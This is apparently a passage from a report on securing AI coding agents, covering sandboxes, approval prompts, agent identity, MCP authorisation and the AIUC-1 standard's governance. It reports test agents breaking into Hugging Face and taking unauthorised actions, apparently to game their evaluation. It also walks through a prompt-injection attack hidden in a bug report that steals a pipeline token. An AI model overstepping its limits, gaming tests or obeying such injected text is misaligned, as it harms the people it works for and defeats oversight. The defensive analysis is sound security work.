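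Cursor combines both approaches. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes the recommended mode, in which shell commands run in a sandbox when they can and a classifier reviews most of the rest. The default list of allowed network addresses covers package registries, code hosts and other development sites. It includes github.com and several cloud storage services where anyone can open an account, so it restricts where data can go less than it might appear to. A stricter setting allows connections only to the addresses in the team's own file.

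Users can also choose Cursor's Run Everything mode, which has neither a sandbox nor a classifier. Administrators can control which modes are available. Cursor's defaults have changed quickly. The recommended mode dates from May 2026, and the option to make the agent ask before reading files outside the project was added only on 1 October.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs remotely, behind a firewall. By default, the firewall allows a recommended list of addresses so that the agent can download packages. If the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. This is useful because the reviewer learns of the attempt while deciding whether to accept the code.

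Since July 2025, repository settings have included an option to disable the firewall completely (GitHub, 2025). Organisations can also control the firewall centrally for all their repositories, but by default it is still configured separately for each one (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). GitHub acknowledges that the firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts.

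| Agent | Default confinement | Reading outside the project | Network access for commands | What a user can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on a developer's machine | Sandbox for commands | Administrators and users can restrict it | None | Sandbox and approvals |
| Claude Code | Classifier; sandbox is optional | Allowed, even with the sandbox on | With the sandbox on, only after approval or review | Classifier and most prompts |
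| Cursor | Sandbox for shell commands where possible, plus classifier | Allowed | Listed development sites | Sandbox and classifier |
| Copilot cloud agent | Cloud environment with a firewall | Developer's disk is out of reach | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list | Firewall |

The last column assumes that an administrator hasn't locked the setting. For a company, those locks matter more than the defaults, because developers under time pressure are likely to remove a limit that keeps breaking their builds.

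### What approval prompts add

Products still ask for approval when an action goes beyond the sandbox. Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of these prompts, and the later figure was 97%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. The experiment with paid testers is much stronger evidence that people stop reading the prompts.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, according to Anthropic. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, but developers also care about and understand what a plan covers. This suggests that asking developers a few questions about goals leads to better supervision than asking them many about shell commands.

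Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. In such a session, a sandbox may be the only control left on the user's machine.

Anthropic introduced its sandbox partly to reduce permission prompts, and in an October 2025 post it reported 84% fewer of them in use by its own staff. That figure measures interruptions, so it doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts alone wouldn't make people reliable reviewers, since the paid testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The sandbox's main benefit is that it limits the harm unreviewed commands can do.

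A classifier can replace the tired human, but it still makes mistakes. Anthropic estimates that auto mode misses about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The miss rate on those attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the attacks were harsher than real traffic, so the rate in ordinary use may differ.

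Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with paid testers because users choose their mode and may prefer manual approval for risky work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm. The result is still consistent with the experiment, and neither supports manual approval as the main defence.

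How much a product can rely on approval prompts also depends on its users. Programmers can often tell what a shell command will do, but most office workers can't, so Anthropic chose a permanent virtual machine for Cowork over more prompts. The same reasoning applies to platforms such as Lovable and Replit, where approval prompts would shift responsibility to customers without making them safer.

### What the incidents show

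Most of the faults Anthropic describes in its own products were in newly written code at the edges of the sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code processed material from a project before the user had agreed to trust it. Claude Code now waits for the user's agreement before it reads and acts on a project's configuration.

In another case, Cowork's egress rule allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product depends on. The rule checked the address but not whose account would receive the data, and an outside researcher showed that files could end up in a stranger's account. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential. It now treats each allowed address as permission to use every function there, and teams that approve whole cloud services for their agents should do the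 same.

In these cases, the established components, such as the virtual machine software and gVisor, worked as intended, but Anthropic's additions failed. The company therefore advises against building custom components where well-tested ones exist. These cases are one vendor's selection of its own faults, so they don't show how common each kind is, but the advice agrees with long experience in computer security.

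In the most serious incident of 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although the test was supposed to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

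At least two boundaries were inadequate, the one between the agents and the one between the test and the outside world. Detection was also slow. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and stopped any internal work on its next model that did not meet strengthened controls.

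The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour on a smaller scale. Its report on 122 runs of cyber tests lists 19 actions that the testers had not authorised. Fifteen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the runs. At least one agent published messages on a public website, so the test environment allowed it to use the internet for something outside its task. The relevant control would have been an egress rule that allowed traffic only to the test's own targets.

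These were test agents working on hacking tasks, and testers often switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. The institute, for example, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that normally block cyber misuse. The figures don't indicate how often a customer's coding agent will leave its task while fixing a bug, but they do show that a capable model may use an opening its operators overlooked, even when no attacker has told it to. A wrong setting is just as possible in an ordinary company, which probably has fewer specialists to notice it.

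Companies can test their own boundaries with fairly little effort. Codex includes a command that runs any program under its sandbox, so a team can check that the sandbox blocks writing a file outside the project and connecting to an unlisted address. The test is worth repeating after updates and settings changes. Anthropic warns that its separate sandbox program will start without a settings file, so a normal start doesn't prove that the team's rules are in force.

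## How the controls depend on identity, access and monitoring

To apply secrets management, secure defaults and containment, an organisation needs to know which agent is acting, what it may do and what it did. A credential broker has to identify the agent requesting a key, the agent must not be able to alter or bypass a merge check, and a sandbox alert is useful only if somebody can trace it to a session. Companies already track this for employees through logins, permissions and logs. Coding agents fit those systems badly because they often act under an employee's login.

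### What a borrowed login hides

Suppose a developer starts an agent in a terminal that is logged in to the company's code host. When the agent pushes a commit, the code host's log names the developer. The security team can't restrict the agent's rights without restricting the developer's, and if the agent misbehaves, revoking its access also locks the developer out. If three agents run in parallel under that login, the log doesn't distinguish their actions from each other's or from the developer's.

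A broker that receives only the developer's login has to apply one rule to the developer and all the agents, and that rule must allow enough access for whichever of them needs the most. If a key later appears in a public log, the broker's records may show that the developer's account used it forty times, but not which session leaked it.

Secure defaults depend more on access. A scan that blocks unsafe code gives little protection if the agent can edit the pipeline that runs it. Once a flaw has got through, records of which agent, model version and rule file produced each change let the team look for the same flaw in the agent's other work and then correct the rule. If the records name only developers, the team has to search the whole codebase.

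A sandbox controls which services a program can contact, but the program's credential determines what it can do there. An agent with a developer's credential can delete every repository the developer can, even if its sandbox lets it reach only the code host.

### Giving an agent its own identity

The usual remedy is a credential that names both the user and the agent. RFC 8693, the standard for exchanging tokens under OAuth, has a field for this purpose. The contents of such a token might look like this:

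`{"sub": "developer-12", "act": {"sub": "coding-agent-7"}, "aud": "test-database", "scope": "read", "exp": 1791370800}`

Here coding-agent-7 is acting for developer-12. The token permits reading and expires at the time in the last field. Only the test database should accept it. An identity service signs the token, so the agent can't change a field without invalidating the signature. The database checks the signature, the intended recipient and the time before it answers, and can record the names of the agent and the developer.

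The agent's rights should then be the overlap of three sets:

rights in force = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's rights

Suppose a developer is allowed to change 40 repositories, the company lets coding agents read code and propose changes but never delete anything, and the task concerns one repository. The agent gets only the permissions that all three limits allow, so it can read that repository and propose changes to it. This also prevents people from using an agent with broader permissions to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves.

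*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that MCP specifies how agents and servers communicate but does not enforce authentication, authorisation or access control. Whoever connects an agent to a company database has to add those checks and limit the agent to the records it needs. Otherwise, an injected instruction can make the agent use all the access the connection provides.

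MCP's authorisation specification describes how to add the checks. According to CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*, servers reached over the web should use OAuth 2.1, encrypted connections and PKCE, a safeguard against stolen login codes. Servers that run on the developer's own machine usually take their credentials from the environment, where the agent may be able to read them.

*MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes the July 2026 update to MCP as its largest since launch. Enterprise AI World's *The Agentic AI Foundation Updates Core Features of the Model Context Protocol* reports that the protocol now requires a check on which login service issued a response. This prevents mix-up attacks, in which a program that uses several login services receives a code from a legitimate one and sends it to a malicious one. The check is useful for coding agents because an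 agent connected to a dozen MCP servers may use nearly as many login services.

The update also lets a company control who can use each MCP server through its identity provider, the system that manages employees' logins. The company should then be able to cut off a departing employee's agents in one place. It still needs other rules for what an agent may do on the servers it is allowed to use.

*Securing the Integration Protocol*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, advises against token passthrough, where an MCP server forwards the token it received to another service. The other service then can't tell the server from the user. The paper also warns against treating MCP's session number as an identity, because it shows only which conversation a message belongs to. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July update removes sessions on the server side, so that mistake should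 become rarer as servers upgrade.

### What AIUC-1 changed in April 2026

AIUC's revision of 15 April 2026 updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, according to CraftedTrust. CraftedTrust sells software for collecting audit evidence, so it benefits if the changes seem important, but the July text of the standard contains the controls it describes. Many of these controls cover agents' connections to other software, through MCP or through A2A, an open protocol from Google for communication between agents.

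The table gives the reported April numbers beside the July wording. The last column follows AIUC's division into shoulds (mandatory) and mays (optional).

| Subject | April number | What the July text asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved MCP servers | B006.1 | Technical limits on the services an agent can reach | Mandatory |
| Caller authentication | B008.2 | Proof of identity from callers of models, MCP servers and other agents | Mandatory |
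| Encryption in transit | B008.3 | Encrypted traffic on the same connections | Mandatory |
| Message signing and schema checks | B008.4 | Signed messages between agents, and checks on the form of tool inputs and outputs | Optional |
| Tool-call logging | D003.3 | Monitoring and records of tool calls | Mandatory |
| Agent identity | A003.3 | A unique, verifiable identity for each agent | Optional |
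| Agent permissions | A003.4 | Separate permissions for each agent, narrowed to the subtask | Optional |
| Third-party access | E009 | Logs of outside connections, sessions and data access | Mandatory, except alerts on unusual patterns |

Some control numbers have since changed. AIUC's July version lists caller authentication as B008.1 and encryption as B008.2, so controls in the two versions are best matched by their wording.

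The mandatory controls protect connections but don't identify which agent is using them. A vendor could authenticate every caller and encrypt all traffic and still have its agents share one service account. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, notes that requirements A001 to A007 are all mandatory, but the mandatory part of A003 covers only limits on data access.

The rules on logging leave a similar gap. CraftedTrust says the April revision extended tool-call logging to MCP tool metadata, and reports of the change mention tool names and parameters. In the July text, D003.3 lists tracking all tool calls as an example, but parameters and results appear only in an optional control under E015. A log without parameters would show that an agent used the shell 300 times, but not which commands it ran. A buyer should ask to see a sample log entry.

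NIST's SP 800-53, the control catalogue for US federal agencies, covers identity, access and monitoring in separate families. Its IA-2 control requires an agency to identify each user and link that identity to processes acting on the user's behalf. This is adequate for a text editor, which does what the user tells it, but NIST describes agents, in AIUC's paraphrase, as programs that take self-directed actions toward a goal set from outside. If an agency links an agent only to its user, it can follow the wording of IA-2 and still be unable to tell the agent's actions from the user's.

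Under another control, IA-9, an agency gives unique identities to the services and applications it selects, which could include its coding agents. NIST could make that choice for everyone in its proposed AI overlays. For now, SP 800-53 and AIUC-1 allow an organisation to identify every agent separately, but neither clearly requires it.

### From approved servers to approved calls

NHIMG's *What breaks when MCP security depends only on an allowlist?* explains that a list of approved MCP servers determines which servers an agent can reach, but not whether a particular tool call is authorised for the task.

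An agent that sorts incoming issues might use a server that can read issues, post comments and merge pull requests. Approving the server gives the agent all three abilities. Approving only the tools for reading and commenting removes merging, but the agent can still comment in any repository its credential covers. A rule on parameters can restrict comments to one repository. D003.1, which is mandatory, gives approved functions and checks on parameters as examples. A schema check would confirm that the comment is text, but it would not stop the agent from posting a stolen key, because the key is also text.

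Approval also goes out of date. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* warns that a trusted server can add tools without notice, so an agent may gain an ability that nobody approved. CIS adds that an update to one of the server's dependencies can also change what the server does. Google Cloud recommends naming the permitted tools in the agent's settings, as Gemini CLI allows, and regularly checking for new ones. It also recommends a cloud-side policy that denies agents access to tools that can change production systems. This policy is the stronger measure because an agent may be able to edit its own settings but shouldn't be able to edit the policy.

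AIUC-1 requires vendors to review user access at least every quarter (B007), but reviewing how agents use their tools and retiring the tools they no longer need is optional (D003). For a coding agent that acquires new MCP servers every few weeks, the tool review probably matters just as much as the access review.

### What to record

In its advice to financial regulators, AIUC recommends recording what the agent received and retrieved, each tool call with its parameters and results, the identity and permissions the agent used, and any human approval. It advises against relying on the model's stated reasoning, which may not match the steps the model took. However, AIUC-1 still suggests logging reasoning traces, where available, in an optional control. Another reason to leave these traces out of a coding agent's logs is that Panfilov and colleagues found private data in hidden reasoning that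 was absent from the visible logs.

E009 covers access by and through third parties. Its logs should show who connected, when and from which network address, as well as which resources they used and for how long. CraftedTrust links the April change to MCP servers and outside agents that can appear while a product is running, after the vendor has finished its usual supplier checks. The log is less useful if an outside agent connects under a person's login, because the entry identifies the person rather than the agent.

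An agent with shell access may be able to delete its own log. The simplest protection is to send each entry immediately to a server the agent can't change. AIUC-1 also has an optional control for tamper-evident logs, and one way to build them is a hash chain. Each entry gets a fingerprint that depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Changing or removing an earlier entry changes every later fingerprint. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all or delete the latest entries, so the team has to keep recent fingerprints somewhere else.

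Detailed records can let investigators reconstruct even a very fast attack. The Agentic AI Foundation describes how investigators pieced together about 17,600 attacker actions spanning four and a half days, including a sandbox escape and a search for credentials. The attacker acted every 22 seconds on average, too fast for anyone to have judged each action as it happened.

### An issue that reaches the build pipeline

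Nakibly and Babo found an attack on the Gemini CLI project in which a bug report hid instructions to steal the pipeline's access token. The example below follows that attack, using a hypothetical pipeline configuration, to show how these controls work together. When someone opens an issue in a public repository, a job starts in which an agent reads the issue, picks one of eight labels and posts a short reply. The job holds a token that can change the repository and a key for publishing packages.

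The attack is dangerous because the agent acts on a stranger's text with the project's rights. Authenticating the caller doesn't stop it, because the attacker uses a genuine GitHub account. Under the overlap rule, an agent working for a stranger would have only a stranger's rights, which in a public repository usually means reading public files and posting comments. The project can come close to this by giving the job a token that allows only those two actions. It could also start the agent only for issues from known contributors, though people would then have to sort most new bug reports by hand.

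Next, the issue's text enters the prompt. Stripping hidden comments would have removed this instruction, but not one in visible text. Hacken, a security company, lists issue descriptions, changelogs and code comments among the places an instruction can hide, and notes that powerful tools make such an instruction more dangerous. AIUC-1 calls for filtering inputs (B005) and monitoring injection attempts (B002), which reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

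If the model follows the instruction, it looks for the token. This is the best point to prevent the theft, because sorting issues requires neither the powerful token nor the publishing key. The project can move both into a separate job that starts only when a maintainer approves a release. The relevant AIUC-1 controls are A003.1, which limits data to what the task needs, and A008, which covers secrets.

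If the token is still there, an attack depends on the agent getting it out. In the real attempt, the agent was instructed to put the token where a later pipeline step could leak it. The agent's step might then make no suspicious connection, so limiting the agent alone isn't enough, and later steps have to treat anything it leaves behind as untrusted. An egress rule may not help either, because the pipeline needs access to GitHub and the token can leak through GitHub's own pages.

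A stricter design is to let the agent return only a label, which a fixed program applies. A choice among eight labels carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. A random key of 36 letters and digits contains 36 × log₂ 62, or about 214 bits, so an attacker would need at least 72 issues to extract it. If the pipeline creates a new token for each run, the attacker would get only useless pieces of different tokens. The design works only if the agent has no other way to write anything, and the project loses the agent's written reply.

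If an attacker obtains the token, a short lifetime limits how long it works, and requiring a colleague's review for every change to the main branch limits what the attacker can alter with it. An alert when the token is used outside its approved scope could reveal the theft, but AIUC-1 makes such alerts optional under E009.

After a leak, an investigator can confirm from the log of tool calls that the agent read the token, provided that the log includes parameters. If the project's agents share one bot account, the investigator may be unable to tell which of the day's runs leaked the token, and revoking the account stops all the agents. The failure plan that AIUC-1 requires under E001 should specify how to preserve the logs and who decides whether to revoke the account.

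Attackers can also get in through pull requests, which can change the agent's configuration files. Claude Code waits for the user's agreement, but an unattended pipeline has no user to give it. The job should therefore load its rules and hooks from the main branch, which strangers can't change, and treat the pull request's versions as ordinary text.

### Where the controls create new problems

Logs can contain the secrets that the other controls protect. A log that records full command parameters will include any password in a command, and one that records results may include the contents of every file the agent opened. AIUC-1 requires safeguards for personal data in logs (A006) and calls in general terms for sanitizing data in stored logs (E015). Its specific control on removing secrets from logs, under A008, is optional.

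A team can replace each secret detected in its logs with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that only someone with a separate key can compute. The same secret always gives the same fingerprint, so an investigator can see where it appeared without reading it. The method misses secrets that the scanner doesn't recognise. The team still has to restrict access to the logs and delete them after a set time.

Monitoring also triggers an alert only after an action has begun, and a single request can leak a token. For actions that a team can't reverse, such as publishing a package or deleting a database, blocking the action or requiring approval is much safer than relying on an alert. For an edit on a separate branch, a log is probably enough, since the team can discard the branch.

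False alarms further delay the response to alerts. At the rate of hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo measured on GitHub, a filter that wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand would produce about 3,300 false alarms for every real attack. A popular project will attract more attacks than average, but its maintainers would still stop reading the alerts long before one flagged a real attack. Automatic blocking avoids the wait for a human but sometimes rejects a legitimate bug report.

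A more basic problem is that agent identity schemes don't match. An agent may use an OAuth token with an MCP server, a bot account on the code host, a machine role in the cloud and an agent card, which is a published description of itself, when it contacts another agent. Each system records a different name. The Agentic AI Foundation has one working group on portable identity and how permissions pass between agents, and another on tracing actions across systems. In the meantime, a team can give each task its own number and have the harness attach it to every request. An investigator can then use the number to match the logs, but it doesn't prove who sent a request, because any program that obtains it can copy it.

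## How a consortium standard is drafted and revised

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in July 2025 and published three revisions between January and July 2026, the last of which added the requirements for coding agents. The company develops the standard with advice from the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group of security leaders and other experts who comment on drafts. Some contributors work for companies that sell the agents AIUC-1 certifies, so buyers have reason to ask how AIUC turns that advice into rules.

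### Who takes part

When AIUC launched publicly, its investors included Nat Friedman, who ran GitHub when it introduced the coding assistant Copilot (Fortune, 2025). Customers had been wary of Copilot, partly because of intellectual property, and Friedman had spent a couple of years looking for a start-up that insured AI. Worries about coding tools therefore helped AIUC raise its first funding, although the first version of AIUC-1 covered AI agents in general.

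LRQA, an assurance company that is piloting the standard, writes that AIUC developed it in partnership with the law firm Orrick, MITRE, Stanford, MIT and the Cloud Security Alliance. AIUC also drew on feedback from more than 100 risk leaders, including security chiefs from Google Cloud and MongoDB. The phrase "in partnership" doesn't specify what each partner did, which could range from writing a section to reading a draft.

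The Consortium began in November 2025 with about 50 members. In February 2026 Schellman (2026), the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1, reported more than 60 security leaders. Datavant, a healthcare data company that joined in June, reported more than 200. It wants to help adapt the standard to agents in clinical settings. A larger group can catch more mistakes in a draft, but coding agents are only one of the Consortium's interests.

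Resilient Cyber, whose author is a member of the Consortium, lists Salesforce, JP Morgan, HubSpot, MongoDB, Oracle, Databricks and Brex among the companies involved. Several of these, such as Salesforce and Databricks, both use and sell AI agents, so the Consortium doesn't divide neatly into buyers and vendors.

### From a proposed risk to a published control

Suppose a user pastes an API key into the chat of a hosted coding platform. Before July 2026, the closest requirements were A006 and A004. A006 covers personal data, which doesn't include API keys. The mandatory part of A004 requires guidance telling people not to enter confidential information, but users can still paste a key despite that guidance. Judging by the current wording of both requirements, a vendor could have met them without checking prompts for keys.

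AIUC took up coding agents publicly in May 2026, when it and Lovable published their list of 75 risks. About two months later, the 15 July release contained A008, which requires vendors to detect credentials in what users type.

Only some of the steps in between are documented. Consortium members comment on drafts. Before the April revision, AIUC reportedly held sessions with more than 120 members and received over 200 comments. AIUC says it then publishes the result in an online registry and keeps a versioned history of changes on its website and GitHub.

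It is much less clear who decides on changes to the standard. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC describes itself as the standard's developer and gives the Consortium no formal power over the text. The submission contains no voting rule, doesn't say who approves changes, and sets out no procedure for responding to comments that AIUC rejects. Presumably AIUC decides, since it owns and publishes the standard. A member whose comment had no effect may never learn whether AIUC disagreed with it or ran out of time to consider it.

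Under E004 of AIUC-1, a vendor must specify which changes to its AI system need approval, name the person accountable for each kind of change and keep evidence of the approval. E008 also requires the vendor to review these decisions quarterly and keep a central record of them. If AIUC published the same information about its own standard, outsiders could trace how a risk became a control.

The July text also has small drafting errors that another round of comments might have caught. A008 lists warning a user about a detected key both as an example under a mandatory control and as a separate optional control, so an auditor has to decide whether a vendor may leave it out. In E004, the list of changes that need approval breaks off mid-phrase ("other changes that drive material").

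### The revisions so far

| Date | Reported changes | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Launch | AI agents in general |
| January 2026 | 26 requirements modified | Clarifications, voice agents, types of evidence |
| 15 April 2026 | 14 requirements and 23 controls updated or added | MCP, agent identity, third-party access |
| 15 July 2026 | 8 requirements and 41 controls | Coding agents |

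The January figure, about half the standard, comes from an anonymous wiki page on AIUC-1. In the same revision, AIUC sorted evidence into four kinds (legal, technical, operational and third-party) and added a questionnaire about what each product can do. The questionnaire makes the standard easier to extend, because AIUC can add a rule on generated code without imposing it on a vendor whose agent only answers customers' calls. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) adds that the January revision clarified existing requirements and introduced controls for voice agents.

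CraftedTrust's April figures combine updated and new controls, so they don't show how much the standard grew. The number of requirements stayed at 49, which means any growth was in the controls under them.

AIUC's own text confirms that the July revision added two requirements, A008 and B010, which have 11 controls between them. If the reported total of 41 changes is right, about 30 of them affected controls elsewhere in the standard, so a vendor that read only the two new requirements would miss most of the revision.

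The three revisions made 48 changes to requirements, almost as many as the 51 requirements now in force. Some requirements, including B006 on unauthorised actions, have changed more than once, so others have kept their wording since the launch. The next revision is due on 15 October 2026.

### Vendors as contributors

Before Lovable, UiPath also helped with a standard it wanted to be certified against. UiPath, which sells software for automating business processes, became a founding technical contributor in November 2025, according to TechIntelPro's *UiPath Becomes Founding Contributor to AIUC-1 Security Standard* (2025). It reportedly received its certificate four months later. Shapefin quotes UiPath's security chief, Scott Roberts, as proud of "helping to shape" the standard.

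There is a good case for involving vendors. Lovable knows more than any outsider about how its customers handle keys and where its safeguards fail. A008 probably benefited from this knowledge, because its mandatory controls cover the points at which a hosted platform handles secrets. Drafters without that experience might have written a rule for a developer's laptop that a hosted platform couldn't apply. Vendors can also tell AIUC when a rule would block so much harmless work that customers would switch the safeguard off.

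The same knowledge gives vendors influence that others can't easily check, because few people outside a company can test its claim that a safeguard is impractical. A contributor can also supply examples from its own product. Auditors may come to treat those examples as the normal way to comply, so a competitor would have to justify a different design. Contributors also see the text early and can prepare for it. AIUC has a reason to listen to vendors because it needs them to seek certificates.

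The July text is consistent with both views. It requires substantial work from platforms like Lovable, such as scanning prompts and storing customers' keys safely. But it leaves sandboxing and the removal of secrets from logs optional, though both would make a coding agent considerably safer. There is no evidence that Lovable or any other vendor asked for these controls to be optional. AIUC may have made sandboxing optional because some agents never run code. But its questionnaire already separates products by capability, so AIUC could have required a sandbox only for agents that run code.

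One alternative is to keep vendors out. Enterprise DNA describes AITSC, an enterprise consortium on AI security that limits participation to practitioners. Its members share incidents and data on how vendors' products performed, under strict confidentiality. Excluding vendors reduces their influence, but the group also loses their knowledge of how the products work. Because of the confidentiality, outsiders can't examine the incidents behind the group's advice.

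Publishing the comments would be a better remedy. If AIUC released each draft with the comments it received, its replies and each commenter's employer, a buyer could see whether a vendor had argued against a mandatory sandbox, and why. Some members would probably comment less frankly in public. AIUC could let them withhold their names and identify them only as working for a vendor, a buyer or neither.

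### How other bodies settle a draft

If a security researcher wants a standard to require every agent to run commands in a sandbox, her chances depend on who publishes the standard.

| Document | Who can comment | Who decides | What an objector can expect | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Consortium members | Presumably AIUC | No described procedure | Quarterly |
| NIST's SP 800-53 and its overlays | Anyone | NIST | Consideration, but no vote | Years between full revisions |
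| ISO standards | Experts, through national standards bodies | National bodies, by ballot | A response from the committee, and a right of appeal for national bodies | About three years to write, then a review at least every five |
| OWASP cheat sheets | Anyone with a GitHub account | Volunteer maintainers | Public discussion | Whenever the maintainers accept an edit |
| OASIS open projects | Anyone who accepts the contribution terms | The project's board and technical leaders | Public discussion | Set by each project |

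The researcher can comment on a NIST public draft without joining anything, but NIST doesn't have to follow her advice, and the process is slow. *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post, estimates that the AI overlays will arrive in late 2026 or 2027. AIUC has revised its standard three times since NIST proposed the overlays. The slower process gives federal agencies more stability. NIST published the fourth revision of SP 800-53 in 2013 and the fifth in 2020, and has made only smaller updates since.

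NIST also runs an AI consortium, but its groups work on topics such as evaluation methods and documentation templates. NIST invites any organisation with relevant technical capabilities to apply and selects participants in the order they submit complete letters. According to ANSI (2026), members then sign a cooperative research agreement. A researcher who only wants to change an overlay can comment as a member of the public without joining.

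At ISO, she would have to persuade her national standards body, which has one vote. A draft passes the main ballot if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 30 bodies vote, eight negative votes block it. A minority can therefore force a change, whereas it is not clear that any group of members can do so at AIUC. But the ISO process is slow. If ISO had begun a standard for coding agents in October 2023, well before Anthropic released Claude Code, the standard would be coming out about now.

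OWASP is the easiest of these bodies to influence. A researcher can write a paragraph on sandboxing and propose it on GitHub, where anyone can read the discussion and the maintainers may accept it within days. But because a cheat sheet can change at any time, it is more suitable for advice than as a basis for certification.

OASIS, a standards consortium, hosts the Coalition for Secure AI as an open project. Contributors work in public repositories, so outsiders can follow much of the work and see who contributed what. Sponsoring companies hold seats on the governing board. The founding sponsors include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so makers of coding agents have influence there.

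AIUC could be more open and still keep its quarterly schedule. A two-week public comment period would take up about 15% of a quarter. Holding one before the July release would have let people outside the Consortium object to the optional sandbox and perhaps spot the unfinished phrase in E004.

### Benefits and costs of quarterly revision

Frequent revision helps most when the technology a standard covers is changing. For example, now that MCP has dropped server-side sessions, a control requiring auditors to inspect them would be out of date. AIUC could correct such a control within three months, while an ISO committee might need years.

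A quarterly revision schedule doesn't guarantee that somebody rereads every line. In the July text, B001 suggests that vendors classify attacks using the 2023 edition of a NIST taxonomy. NIST published a newer edition in March 2025, which AIUC cites elsewhere in the same submission. The outdated reference has remained through three revisions, though it does little harm because it is only an example.

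Auditors do much of the extra work that a revision creates. They must learn the new text, update their checklists and work out which version applies to audits already under way. Suppose an audit began in early July and finished in August. The July revision added A008 and B010 to the standard halfway through. If the auditor keeps to the April text, the certificate will already be out of date on secrets and generated code when it is issued. If the auditor switches to the July text, the vendor will have to provide evidence it hadn't expected to need.

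Buyers have a similar problem when they compare vendors, because a vendor audited in May did not have to meet A008 or B010, while one audited in September against the July text did. In its advice on financial firms, AIUC recommends that an assurance record identify the version of the criteria. A buyer should ask which version each AIUC-1 certificate is based on before treating two certificates as equivalent.

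Guides written by other companies also go out of date. AIUC revised the standard in January and again in April, but Mindgard's guide, which it presents as current to mid-2026, calls the January revision new. A company that prepared for an audit with such a guide could miss an entire revision.

When part of an AI system changes, AIUC generally prefers to reassess only the affected part, provided that the rest is demonstrably unaffected. Auditors could reduce the work by treating a revision of the standard the same way and checking only the changed controls. For the July revision, they would examine 8 requirements instead of 51. This would require a very exact changelog, because auditors have to distinguish a control with a new meaning from one that only has a new number.

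Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certifications from SAS 70 to SOC 2, observes that each new certification takes several cycles to settle, as auditors compete, vendors learn and buyers ask better questions. AIUC-1 is at the start of that process, and changing its rules every quarter probably slows it down because people have less time to learn from each version. AIUC could update the examples every quarter and the mandatory controls once a year, but a serious gap might then stay open for most of a year unless AIUC allowed urgent exceptions.

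The standard's stability also depends on its publisher. arc42, a website on software quality, cautions that AIUC-1 is a commercial initiative driven by one small company. If AIUC were sold or ran out of money, its members would have no obvious way to continue the standard. An ISO standard doesn't depend on any single company.

### Crosswalks between standards

A crosswalk lists which requirements in one document correspond to passages in another, which helps vendors reuse evidence they collected for one standard when they move to the next. LRQA says AIUC-1 puts into practice principles from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO 42001, the EU AI Act and MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Shapefin goes further and describes AIUC-1 as consolidating the first three. An AIUC-1 certificate does not show compliance with the EU AI Act, however, because matching passages seldom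 require exactly the same thing.

For example, SP 800-53 control IA-5(7) calls for agencies to keep unencrypted fixed credentials, such as hardcoded passwords, out of their applications. A008.2 calls for vendors to keep secrets out of the code their agents generate. A crosswalk could reasonably link the two. But an agency might meet IA-5(7) by scanning its own repositories, which wouldn't show whether a vendor's agent avoids hardcoding keys. Nor would the vendor's safeguard show that the agency's older code is free of hardcoded credentials.

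A useful crosswalk therefore states how two requirements relate. If requirement B includes everything in requirement A (A ⊆ B), evidence that a vendor meets B is enough for A. If they only overlap, the vendor needs further evidence for the rest of A. Overlap also doesn't carry over from one crosswalk to another, because A may overlap with B, and B with C, while A and C have nothing in common. Someone who maps AIUC-1 to the EU AI Act through ISO 42001 can link two unrelated requirements.

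AIUC's submission includes a crosswalk from the Financial Stability Board's twelve proposed practices to AIUC-1 controls. AIUC calls the crosswalk illustrative and says it covers only parts of the practices. Most of the controls listed for cyber risk are mandatory, but all of those listed for human oversight are optional, so a bank that relies on the crosswalk for human oversight needs to find out which controls the vendor chose.

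Every revision creates work for the maintainer of a crosswalk. If AIUC changes 14 requirements, as it did in April, and each corresponds to a passage in all four of the frameworks LRQA lists, the maintainer has to recheck 56 links. Renumbering, as with B008.2 in July, can also introduce errors that are hard to notice, because an old crosswalk still leads to a real control, but the wrong one. A crosswalk therefore needs to give the versions of both documents it compares.

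## What a certificate shows and what critics dispute

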